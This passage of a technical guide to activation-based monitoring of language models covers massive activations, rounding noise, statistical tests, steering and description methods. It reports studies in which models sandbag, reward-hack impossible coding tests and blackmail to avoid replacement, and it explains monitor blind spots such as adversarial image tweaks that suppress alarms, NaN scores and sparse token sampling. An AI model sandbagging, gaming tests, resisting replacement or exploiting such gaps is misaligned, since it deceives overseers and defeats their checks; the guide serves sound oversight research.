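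Massive activations can still disturb a monitor. If a probe gives a weight of 0.01 to a channel with a value of 1,000, that channel adds 10 to the score. The score then spikes at the first token of every prompt, and a monitor that takes the maximum over tokens will flag every prompt. Massive activations also distort distances between activations. A 1% change in the massive value is a shift of 10, while a shift of 0.1 in each of the other 4,095 channels adds up to a Euclidean distance of only 6.4. An anomaly detector that uses plain Euclidean distance would respond mostly to the massive channel, even though it carries the least information about the text.

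An operator can avoid most of this problem by leaving out the first token and rescaling each channel by its usual variation. Listing the affected channels in advance also helps, and the operator can find them by running a few unrelated texts through the model and looking for the largest values at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues found that the affected channels were 788, 1384 and 4062.

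### Massive activations in images

A vision-language model cuts an image into patches and turns them into tokens that the language model processes alongside the text. Some of these image tokens also develop massive activations, called *visual spikes*. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 25 open models, using 300 photographs for each. They counted a value as a visual spike if it was 100 or more and also at least 1,000 times the typical size in its layer.

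Ten of the 25 models had visual spikes, in anywhere from 1.7% to 100% of photographs depending on the model. Visual spikes occur in the same channels as text spikes but usually in deeper layers. In one example from Qwen3-VL-8B, the text token's value jumped at layer 6 and an image token's at layer 16. The affected image token also varies between photographs, so skipping the first token doesn't remove these spikes. The tokens most likely to spike are those that have least in common with the rest of the image, often in plain background such as sky.

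The number of tokens that count as spikes depends heavily on the definition. Earlier work often compared a channel with the other channels of the same token instead of with the whole layer. By that measure, at the usual cut-off, 83% to 100% of image tokens counted as spikes in 21 of the 25 models, compared with at most 1% by the stricter, whole-layer measure.

Small changes to a photograph can create a visual spike or move it. The researchers tested ten models on 200 questions each, applying six common kinds of image corruption, such as noise and increased brightness. Across these 12,000 tests, corruption created a spike 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. The model's yes-or-no answer stayed the same in 73.5% to 96.5% of cases. The overall share of questions with a spike can stay nearly the same even when many individual results change. For Qwen3-VL-32B, brightening the images lowered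 that share only from 41% to 39%, but 39 questions gained a spike and 43 lost one.

A deliberate attack can create or remove visual spikes with even smaller changes to the image. In nine of the ten models, changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 255 was enough, and the yes-or-no answer stayed the same in at least 93% of attempts. The attack requires the model's weights. Anyone who has them could set off an alarm based on large activations with an image that looks normal to a person, or prevent the alarm that a spike would have caused.

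Visual spikes may still have a function, a question Ngnawé and colleagues leave open. In eight models, suppressing the spikes left 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers unchanged. But Molmo2-8B kept only 53% of its image captions word for word, compared with 88% when the researchers removed a random direction instead. For Pixtral-12B, the figures were 13% and 63%. For a monitor, the safer conclusion is that a visual spike by itself is weak evidence of anything unusual in the image.

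### Why the same text gives different numbers

Computers store activations with a limited number of digits. *Bfloat16*, a common 16-bit format, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If a computer rounds to bfloat16 after every addition, the order of the additions changes the result:

*(256 + 1) + 1 = 256*

*256 + (1 + 1) = 258*

In the first line, the number format can't represent 257, so the computer rounds it back to 256 both times. Graphics processors usually keep more digits while adding, so real errors are smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result.

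Each activation comes from sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts and computes them simultaneously, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from attention code in which the batch size determines the number of parts. The same request can therefore produce slightly different activations when other people's requests arrive at the same time.

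An operator can easily miss this in testing. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can give identical results every time for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in. A test on an idle server may therefore give the same results every time, while results on the live service vary. *Vosti* (2026) lists other settings that can change results, including splitting long prompts into chunks, drafting several tokens ahead, and reusing or recomputing the cache.

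Serving engines can prevent the variation with slower, *batch-invariant* routines, which give a token the same result whatever the batch. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed exact repeatability forced the whole batch onto these routines and cut throughput by 56%. That slowdown is a serious drawback for live traffic but matters little when rechecking a few suspicious requests. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown through scheduling, because most of the ordinary routines it tested give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape.

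### How much rounding affects probes

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how these differences affect a monitor. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in the number formats float32, bfloat16 and float16. The 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. They read four layers at the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the answer. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one configuration and tested it on the others.

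Changing only the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved the activation vector at the last prompt token by 1.3% of its length in Llama, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. The shift was about eight times smaller in float16, as expected from rounding, because float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16 and 2³ is 8. In float32, Llama's and Qwen's prompt activations were almost always identical to the last bit across batch sizes.

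The differences had no consistent direction. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 texts moved the activations about as far as increasing it from 4 to 8, as if each batch size added its own random noise. The differences also grew little with depth, and deeper layers were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

A 1% movement in the activations rarely changes a probe's classification, partly because most of the movement is usually in directions the probe doesn't measure. In a list of 4,096 numbers, an error in a random direction typically has a component along the probe's direction of only 1/64 of its length, so the score moves as if the activations had shifted by about 0.016% instead of 1%. This is only a rough guide, since Khatri found that rounding errors are larger in directions where the activations vary more. But it suggests that rounding can move a score from 0.499 to 0.501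 and is very unlikely to move one from 0.11 to 0.92.

Across all the changes of batch size and format, only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed, or about one in 1,300. Answers were less stable:

| Difference between the two runs | Different token at position 20 | Verdicts changed, prompt | Verdicts changed, position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, float16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
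| Batch size, bfloat16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| float32 against bfloat16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |

In the last row, the Llama and Qwen runs also used different graphics processors, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The float16 row leaves out Gemma.

The verdicts changed mainly because the generated text changed. The models always picked the most probable token, so no random sampling was involved. But if the top two candidates have probabilities of 30.01% and 30.00%, a rounding error can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on different text. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first token of 2.1% of answers but only 0.14% of probe verdicts on the same prompts. Close ties are far more common when choosing among more than a hundred thousand tokens than when choosing between two classes.

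At the 20th token, a quarter of the bfloat16 answers had a different token. Across all the changes Khatri tested, 12.9% of verdicts at that position changed when the texts differed, and 0.15% changed when the texts matched at every recorded token. With bfloat16, about 26% of answers differed somewhere, and 13.2% of the verdicts on those answers changed, which accounts for 3.4 of the 3.63 percentage points in the table.

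This matters mostly when engineers investigate an alarm. A service that samples tokens at random already gives different answers to repeated requests. But an engineer who fixes every setting, reruns a flagged request and sees no spike in the scores may conclude that the alarm was a glitch, when the model wrote a different answer the second time.

These results are reassuring about probes on prompts, but both tasks were fairly easy, and live services often use batches much larger than 16. A safety probe with a very strict threshold may also have more borderline cases. However, Khatri found that the share of positive cases caught at a false positive rate of 1% changed by at most 0.34 percentage points.

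### Why accuracy hides the changes

Accuracy measures how many verdicts are right, not which ones. Suppose a monitor judges the same 1,000 messages on two runs. On the second run, 14 verdicts change from right to wrong and 13 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, although 27 messages get a different verdict.

Khatri's results follow this pattern. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points on average, but 2.76% of verdicts changed, about nine times that figure. The changes were almost evenly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, so it would not have revealed these changes either. To check whether a monitor is stable, an operator should run it twice on the same texts and count the verdicts that differ.

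Rounding affects nearest-neighbour methods more than probes. If the tenth and eleventh neighbours lie at distances of 1.000 and 1.001, a 1% movement can easily swap them. For prompts processed in bfloat16, changing the batch size gave an average overlap of 0.95 between the old and new sets of ten nearest neighbours, where overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either set. That corresponds to roughly one text in four exchanging one of its ten neighbours. At the 20th token of the answer, the overlap was below 0.5 because many of the texts had changed.

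How much this matters depends on how the detector uses the neighbours. Swapping two neighbours at almost the same distance hardly affects a score based on the distance to the tenth neighbour, but it can change the label if the detector assigns one by a vote among the neighbours. Khatri measured only the overlap, so an operator would still need to count how many alarms change.

### When the numbers become invalid

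Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Gemma 3 4B's residual stream exceeded this limit when Khatri ran the model in float16, and most of its activations became *NaN* ("not a number"). Other developers attribute the large values to the model's scaling of its token embeddings and to the large weights it applies after normalisation.

A value above float16's limit becomes infinity. If the software then divides the list by its length, which is also infinite, it stores the undefined result as NaN. Almost any further calculation with NaN gives NaN again, so it spreads through the later layers. In Gemma, the third layer still had ordinary numbers, but all values at the three deeper layers Khatri recorded were NaN for every text and batch size, as were the model's scores for the next token. Khatri discarded all Gemma results in float16, which reduced the number of probes from 864 to 768. Gemma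 ran normally in bfloat16, which has fewer digits but covers about the same range as float32.

Invalid numbers can prevent a monitor from raising an alarm. In standard computer arithmetic, NaN ("not a number") is never greater than a threshold, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5 won't raise one when the score is NaN. A single NaN also makes any average that includes it NaN. The monitor therefore needs a separate alarm for invalid values.

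### Checking a new spike

Suppose a probe's score suddenly rises at one token. The following checks take little time compared with an investigation of what the spike means.

1. **Is it at the first token or in a known channel?** The operator can recompute the score without the channels that usually hold massive activations. If the spike in the score disappears, the architecture is the likely cause. For image tokens, the channel is a better guide than the position.

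2. **Does it appear on a second run?** The operator should replay the stored prompt and answer instead of asking for a new answer. Trying several batch sizes shows how far rounding moves the score, and batch-invariant routines or float32 can remove most of that variation. A verdict that keeps changing belongs to a borderline case.

3. **Did both runs read the same text?** A comparison should match the two runs token by token, including any hidden instructions that the service adds. Scores after the first difference describe different texts, so a disagreement there says nothing about rounding.

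4. **Are all the numbers valid?** The operator should look for NaN and infinity at every layer the probe reads, before any averaging. If either appears, the score is meaningless, and so is the absence of an alarm on other requests that ran in the same configuration.

5. **Did the software or hardware change recently?** If similar spikes began when the operator changed the engine version, graphics processor, number format, batch limit or cache setting, replaying the same texts on the old configuration will show whether they disappear.

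## Testing whether a pattern means anything

A spike that passes those checks can still be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, the model may not use the information behind it, or the detector may be mislabeled. Suppose an agent has deleted a user's backups, and engineers find an internal feature that was unusually active just before the deletion. They can test whether chance could explain the spike, change the feature's activity to see whether the agent behaves differently, and try to find out what the activity represented.

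### How many patterns chance produces

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed by chance alone. If the engineers test 100,000 sparse autoencoder features and accept any with a p-value below 1 in 1,000, about 100 will pass even if none has anything to do with the deletion. If they test every feature on each of 1,000 tokens, they run 100 million tests, and about 100,000 will pass by chance. An engineer who scrolls through activations until something looks interesting is running all these tests without counting them.

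The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable overall error by the number of tests:

*5% / 100,000 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million*

At this threshold, the chance that one or more irrelevant features pass is at most 5%, no matter how the features depend on one another. But many real effects of moderate size will also fail.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass, instead of the chance of a single false finding. The engineers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and give the feature at rank k its own limit:

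*limit = k × 5% / 100,000*

They then find the last feature in the list that is within its limit, and keep it and every feature above it. Here are five invented p-values, in ten-millionths, with every later feature over its limit:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| 3 | 16 | 15 | No |
| 4 | 18 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 90 | 25 | No |

The engineers keep the first four because the fourth is within its limit, even though the third exceeds its own. Bonferroni would keep only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of leads to investigate, while Bonferroni suits a firm claim about one feature in an incident report.

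Very small p-values require a lot of data. With 10,000 harmless requests for comparison, the smallest p-value the engineers can measure directly is about 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the Bonferroni threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about two million. It is usually easier to choose features using one set of deletions and test them on a fresh set. If 100 irrelevant features pass the first test at 1 in 1,000, on average 0.1 will pass the second at the same level.

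### Random labels, directions and networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of spots it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe classified the reviews better than chance.

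A correction for multiple tests should remove correlations that arise by chance. It won't remove an effect that is well above chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a network with random weights. Such a network still turns different words into different lists of numbers, so a probe can learn which lists belong to "excellent" and "superb" even though the network has learned nothing about praise.

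Sparse autoencoders can find features that seem meaningful even in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They scored at about chance when the researchers represented a word with new random numbers each time it appeared, so the high scores probably depended on features that recognise particular words.

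The trained and random networks did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens each feature responded to. In trained networks this variety increased in later layers, as it should for features that represent abstract concepts, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on the word "backups" is therefore weak evidence that the model has represented a plan to delete the backups, even if the feature's description sounds convincing.

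The engineers can run their whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and count only what the trained model adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of the network, or using a partly trained version, to find out where an effect comes from.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across different starts. An engineer can test a feature by training a second autoencoder from different random numbers and checking whether it has a feature that responds to the same cases. If it doesn't, the first feature may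 still be useful, but the engineer shouldn't treat it as a natural unit of the model's computation.

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes in 2019. The researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "delete" might always be 1 and "folder" always 0. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it gets 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, its high accuracy is only weak evidence about the model. The difference, here 7 percentage points, is the probe's *selectivity*.

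Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used simpler baselines. They wanted to know whether the activations of Llama 3.3 70B distinguish test prompts from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. These were the results on one collection of prompts:

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
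| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

The probe clearly detects more than length or punctuation. But the researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 80 layers and used the same collection to choose the best one, while the random directions came only from the chosen layer. A fairer comparison would also select the best random directions from all 80 layers. That would probably narrow the gap without closing it, because the probe also worked on several other collections. The researchers noticed that prompts it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified some users' maths questions as benchmark questions. Its success may therefore depend partly on aspects of format that counting special characters doesn't capture.

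Passing all these comparisons shows that the activations contain the information and that the model's training helped put it there. The model might still not use it.

### Changing the activations

Engineers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting that direction, and comparing what the model does with and without the change. They also need to steer with unrelated directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's output.

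Nguyen and colleagues studied *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They asked Llama 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It normally got 58.6% right, but only 15.6% when told to sandbag. They then steered the sandbagging model and measured how much of the 43-point loss it recovered. Steering with evaluation-awareness probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, although one of the probes had predicted test prompts well. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature for Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered about 21%.

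The emoticon result has a simple possible explanation. The questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% right. A recovery of 21.8%, the best result for that feature, corresponds to

*15.6% + 0.218 × 43.0% = 25.0%*

The best result for any feature was a recovery of about 25%, or 26.4% accuracy. Disrupting a model that is deliberately choosing wrong answers could raise its accuracy to this level without uncovering any hidden knowledge, so even the features related to sandbagging may mostly have made the model's answers more random. By contrast, adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was in real use recovered 83%.

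### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger steering result in Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that represent 171 emotions.

For each emotion, researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, when the emotion should be clear, and then across stories. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the mean for all emotions to isolate what was particular to that emotion. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect differences unrelated to emotion.

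To check whether the directions detected more than emotional vocabulary, researchers varied a single number in an otherwise fixed message. As the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken rose towards a dangerous level, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell. This is a good test because the wording stays almost the same while the meaning changes.

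The researchers then measured activity along the "desperate" direction during a programming task that Claude couldn't honestly complete. Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, and one test required an impossible speed. Activity was low during the first attempt and rose as the tests kept failing. It was also high when Claude noticed that all the test lists had evenly spaced numbers, which a formula can add up quickly, and decided to use one. The resulting function passed the tests but would give wrong answers on many other lists. Exploiting the tests like this, instead of doing the task, is called *reward hacking*. Activity fell once the tests passed, rose partway back while Claude checked the solution, and then fell again.

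That pattern could merely accompany failure, so the researchers steered along the direction in seven impossible programming tasks and in a fictional scenario where Claude could use blackmail to avoid replacement. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length. In the table, it is 0.05 for blackmail and up to about 0.1 for reward hacking.

| Behaviour | Direction | Rate when subtracted | Rate when added |
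|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | Desperate | about 5% | about 70% |
| Reward hacking | Calm | about 65% | about 10% |

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the unsteered model blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. These tests used an early, unreleased version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails.

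Other emotions had different effects, so an arbitrary disturbance of this size would probably not have done the same. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and subtracting "nervous" increased it. Adding a little "angry" also increased blackmail, but when a lot was added, Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

Steering Claude towards desperation sometimes increased cheating even though its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A monitor that reads only the text could look for the cheating itself, but it would have found no sign of desperation.

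The study doesn't claim that Claude feels desperate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the term "functional emotions" is only partly justified, because the directions change Claude's output without causing the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. The direction's value for monitoring depends on whether activity along it predicts harmful behaviour.

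### Emotion spikes as an early warning

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their directions as real-time monitors. If the direction for desperation or anger became very active, the service could examine the output more closely, alert a person, or steer the model towards calm. Anthropic argues that this might work better than a list of forbidden behaviours because desperation can precede many kinds of misconduct.

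Both publications present this as a possibility. The evidence for it comes from evaluations, written prompts and training transcripts, not from a trial on live traffic. It therefore doesn't show how often such an alarm would be correct.

The study's examples suggest that false alarms would be common. The "desperate" direction became active when a user had lost their job and received an eviction notice, and also when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget in a long coding session. The "panicked" direction became active when a search found no user with the name in the task. The "angry" direction became active when Claude refused to design features that would addict children, so an alarm for anger would flag Claude for behaving well.

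Ignoring the user's text wouldn't solve this, because the researchers measured the response to the eviction notice at a token in the model's turn, just before the answer began. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it is the user's, a story character's or the assistant's.

A silent trial could check whether, after several failed tests, desperation was higher before Claude cheated than before it admitted that the task was impossible. If it wasn't, the alarm would add little to ordinary logs, which already show the failed tests.

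### Whether the direction caused this particular act

Steering shows what happens when someone adds activity along a direction inside a model, but not whether that direction caused an act in a run where nobody intervened. The added activity may be stronger than anything that occurs naturally. In a run without steering, the model may have cheated for another reason while activity along the desperation direction happened to be high.

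To investigate one incident, the engineers can replay the run up to the spike, return the activity to its usual level and let the model continue. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the change is

*new activations = old activations − (projection − usual projection) × d*

Suppose the projection onto "desperate" usually equals 1 and reached 5 before the deletion. The engineers would subtract 4d to return it to 1. Subtracting 10d would leave the projection at −5, far below normal, and any change in behaviour might come from that unusual state instead of from removing the spike.

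One changed run proves little because the model's output varies from run to run. On the list task, Claude cheated in 30% of runs without steering. If the engineers remove the spike and Claude doesn't cheat on the next run, there was a 70% chance of that result even if the removal had no effect. The chance of nine runs in a row without cheating would be 4%. The engineers should also continue the original run from the spike many times without removing it, because the rate of cheating from that point may differ from 30%.

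A negative result is also ambiguous. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and when researchers disable one, another may compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*. If removing the spike doesn't change the behaviour, the spike may have been irrelevant or one of several sufficient causes.

### Turning activations into descriptions

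Steering doesn't reveal what an unfamiliar direction represents. Someone who finds a strange spike has no set of 1,200 stories to compare it with, and may not know which concept to look for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method Anthropic developed for this situation. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the pair when the copy is close to the original:

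*share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean)*

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activations every time, and a score of 1 means it is a perfect copy. If the description leaves out something important, the second model can't restore it, so training favours informative descriptions.

This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and some early runs produced gibberish that the second model could still decode. The researchers therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the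 words' ordinary meaning.

Researchers used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

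In another test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this. An investigator who saw only the text might have suspected that Claude had invented the result.

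Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, had the second model convert the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description had captured something that affects the output, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

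### Finding beliefs the model didn't write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that Claude did not express. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found awareness in more than 5% of answers, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness. Steering the model towards awareness raised the measured level, and steering it away lowered it.

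The agreement between these experiments is good evidence that the method detects something related to evaluation awareness. The 5% cut-off is less convincing. It comes from only 50 ordinary coding conversations, of which the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The true rate for ordinary conversations could be as high as about 12%, so evaluations with rates only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. In the blackmail scenario, the method also found less awareness than Claude expressed in writing, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from an answer thousands of tokens long.

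In a harder test, an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained this version on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the *reward models* that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why it did so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the natural language autoencoder's descriptions didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. They also didn't help when an agent could search the early training data, where a simple search quickly found the invented study.

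There are two reasons to be cautious about this success. The model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it already contained information about the invented study. Its mentions of reward-model bias could come from that information as well as from the activations. The researchers had also widened the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which the old rules undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence.

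### Plausible descriptions that are false

Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description cited a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text never mentioned. As in this example, statements about the general theme are more often true than statements about names or quotations. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more reliable than those that appear once. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the activations became easier to reconstruct.

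The researchers can count these errors by comparing the description with the text. They can't do the same for a description such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader", because nobody has a separate record of the model's plans. Such a description can fit the incident and still be false. The model that writes the description is good at producing plausible text, and may infer a likely motive that the activations don't contain.

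An engineer can partially check a statement in the description by deleting it and measuring how much worse the second model's reconstruction becomes. On average, deleting a true statement worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true. A better check is to test a prediction based on the description. For example, if the agent deleted the backups because it took them for duplicates, then changing the prompt to say that they are the only copies should make deletion less common.

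The method is also too slow to run at every token. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token in a 1,000-token answer would mean generating about 500,000 tokens. Describing only a spike and the nine tokens before it takes about 5,000. A probe can therefore monitor every token, and an investigator can use the autoencoder afterwards on the few that matter.

### Words the model is ready to say

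A quicker method gives single words instead of paragraphs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the model's final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying new activations by this average and converting the product into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

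Averaging matters because it separates what the activations generally make the model likely to say from their effect in a single prompt. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens's word lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lists sometimes included "fake" and "fictional". Removing those representations could cause harmful behaviour that had been absent before, so Claude's good behaviour in such tests may partly depend on recognising them as tests. The lists also included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to score well with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code.

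For Llama 3.1 8B, computing the full list of words for one token at one layer would take about 1.1 billion operations, or 7% of the computation the model does on that token. Checking a few chosen words takes far fewer operations, because each word's direction works like a linear probe. An operator could watch for "trick" at every token, but would need to measure how often the word appears in conversations about card tricks.

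The lens lists single words, which leave less room for a made-up explanation but more for the engineer to interpret. "Trick" before a deletion could refer to deceiving the user, a clever command, or someone else's attempt to deceive the agent. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and near the end they mainly show the next word. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that the model can express as a single token, so the model may be representing deception in another form even if "trick" doesn't appear in the list.

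## Signals that were not read or not recorded

A monitor's records can look normal even when something unusual happened. The monitor may have skipped the layer or token where a signal occurred, or read the value without saving it. It may not have been running on that system at the time, or the record may be false. An investigator needs to know which of these happened because the remedies differ. For example, reading more tokens helps to catch brief signals but can't correct a false record.

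### Skipped tokens and layers

A monitor that reads every tenth token catches a three-token event only if it happens to read one of those three tokens. If the event is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance is 3 in 10. In general, for an event of L tokens and a monitor that reads one token in every k,

*chance of reading the event = L / k, or 1 if L is at least k*

The monitor could instead pick tokens at random, with a 10% chance of reading each one. This takes the same amount of computation on average but catches fewer events:

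| Length of the event | Every tenth token | Random 10% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10% | 10% |
| 3 tokens | 30% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 100% | 65% |
| 20 tokens | 100% | 88% |

Random picks sometimes leave long gaps, while a fixed schedule of every tenth token never skips more than nine in a row. But a fixed schedule works badly on text that repeats at regular intervals. Suppose an agent writes a table with five rows of 20 tokens each, and the same three-token event occurs at the same point in every row. The monitor catches either all five events or none of them, so its chance of catching any is 30%. With random picks, the chance is 79%. Reading one random token from each block of ten gives a little over 80% and never leaves a gap of more than 18 tokens, so it is a good compromise when an operator can't read every token.

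The same calculation applies to layers. If one layer adds a signal to the residual stream and another cancels it three layers later, a monitor that reads every eighth layer has a 3 in 8 chance of reading a layer where the signal is present. If it also reads only every tenth token, its chance of reading a three-token event falls to about 11%. Even if the monitor reads the event, it may average the signal away and fail to raise an alarm.

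### Requests that nobody audits

An operator might read everything in a small share of requests instead. Suppose the operator audits 1% of requests at random, and a rare event occurs in five requests. The chance that the audit misses all five is

*0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 95%*

The operator would have to audit 45% of all requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five. If the audit also samples tokens, reading only every tenth one, it has a 0.3% chance of catching each three-token event and a 98.5% chance of missing all five.

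A random audit that finds no problems is weak evidence that rare ones are absent. Random audits are much better for measuring common faults. If a fault affects 1% of traffic, a random audit of 10,000 requests will contain about 100 examples.

### Gaps in a published study

Khatri's study of rounding recorded each answer only at its 5th, 10th and 20th tokens. If two runs differed only from the 11th token to the 19th, comparing the recorded tokens would show no difference between them. Khatri acknowledges that the study can find only the first recorded position where two runs disagree, and that the real disagreement may have begun earlier.

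The recordings also left out the tokens, so Khatri had to work out afterwards whether two runs had written the same words. One method compared activations at the third layer, which mostly reflect the token the model is processing. The activations of two runs typically differed by about 0.3% of the vector's length when the runs were on the same token, and by about 100% when they were on different ones. Khatri counted any difference above 10% as a different token.

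The other method recovered the tokens directly. Khatri had saved the models' scores for every possible next token, and the models always output the token with the highest score, so the saved scores showed which token was output at each position. This wouldn't work for a service that draws tokens at random, because the scores give only the probability of each token.

A token's number takes four bytes to store. The list of scores for Llama 3.1 8B has 128,256 entries and takes about 257 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. Anyone who records activations should save the token numbers too, since they take almost no space and may be impossible to recover later.

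These gaps probably don't weaken Khatri's finding that probes are stable on identical text. Some runs that matched at every recorded token may have contained different words in between, and attention would have carried the effects of those words forward to the 20th token. For text that was truly identical, verdicts may change even less often than the study suggests.

### States that each token overwrites

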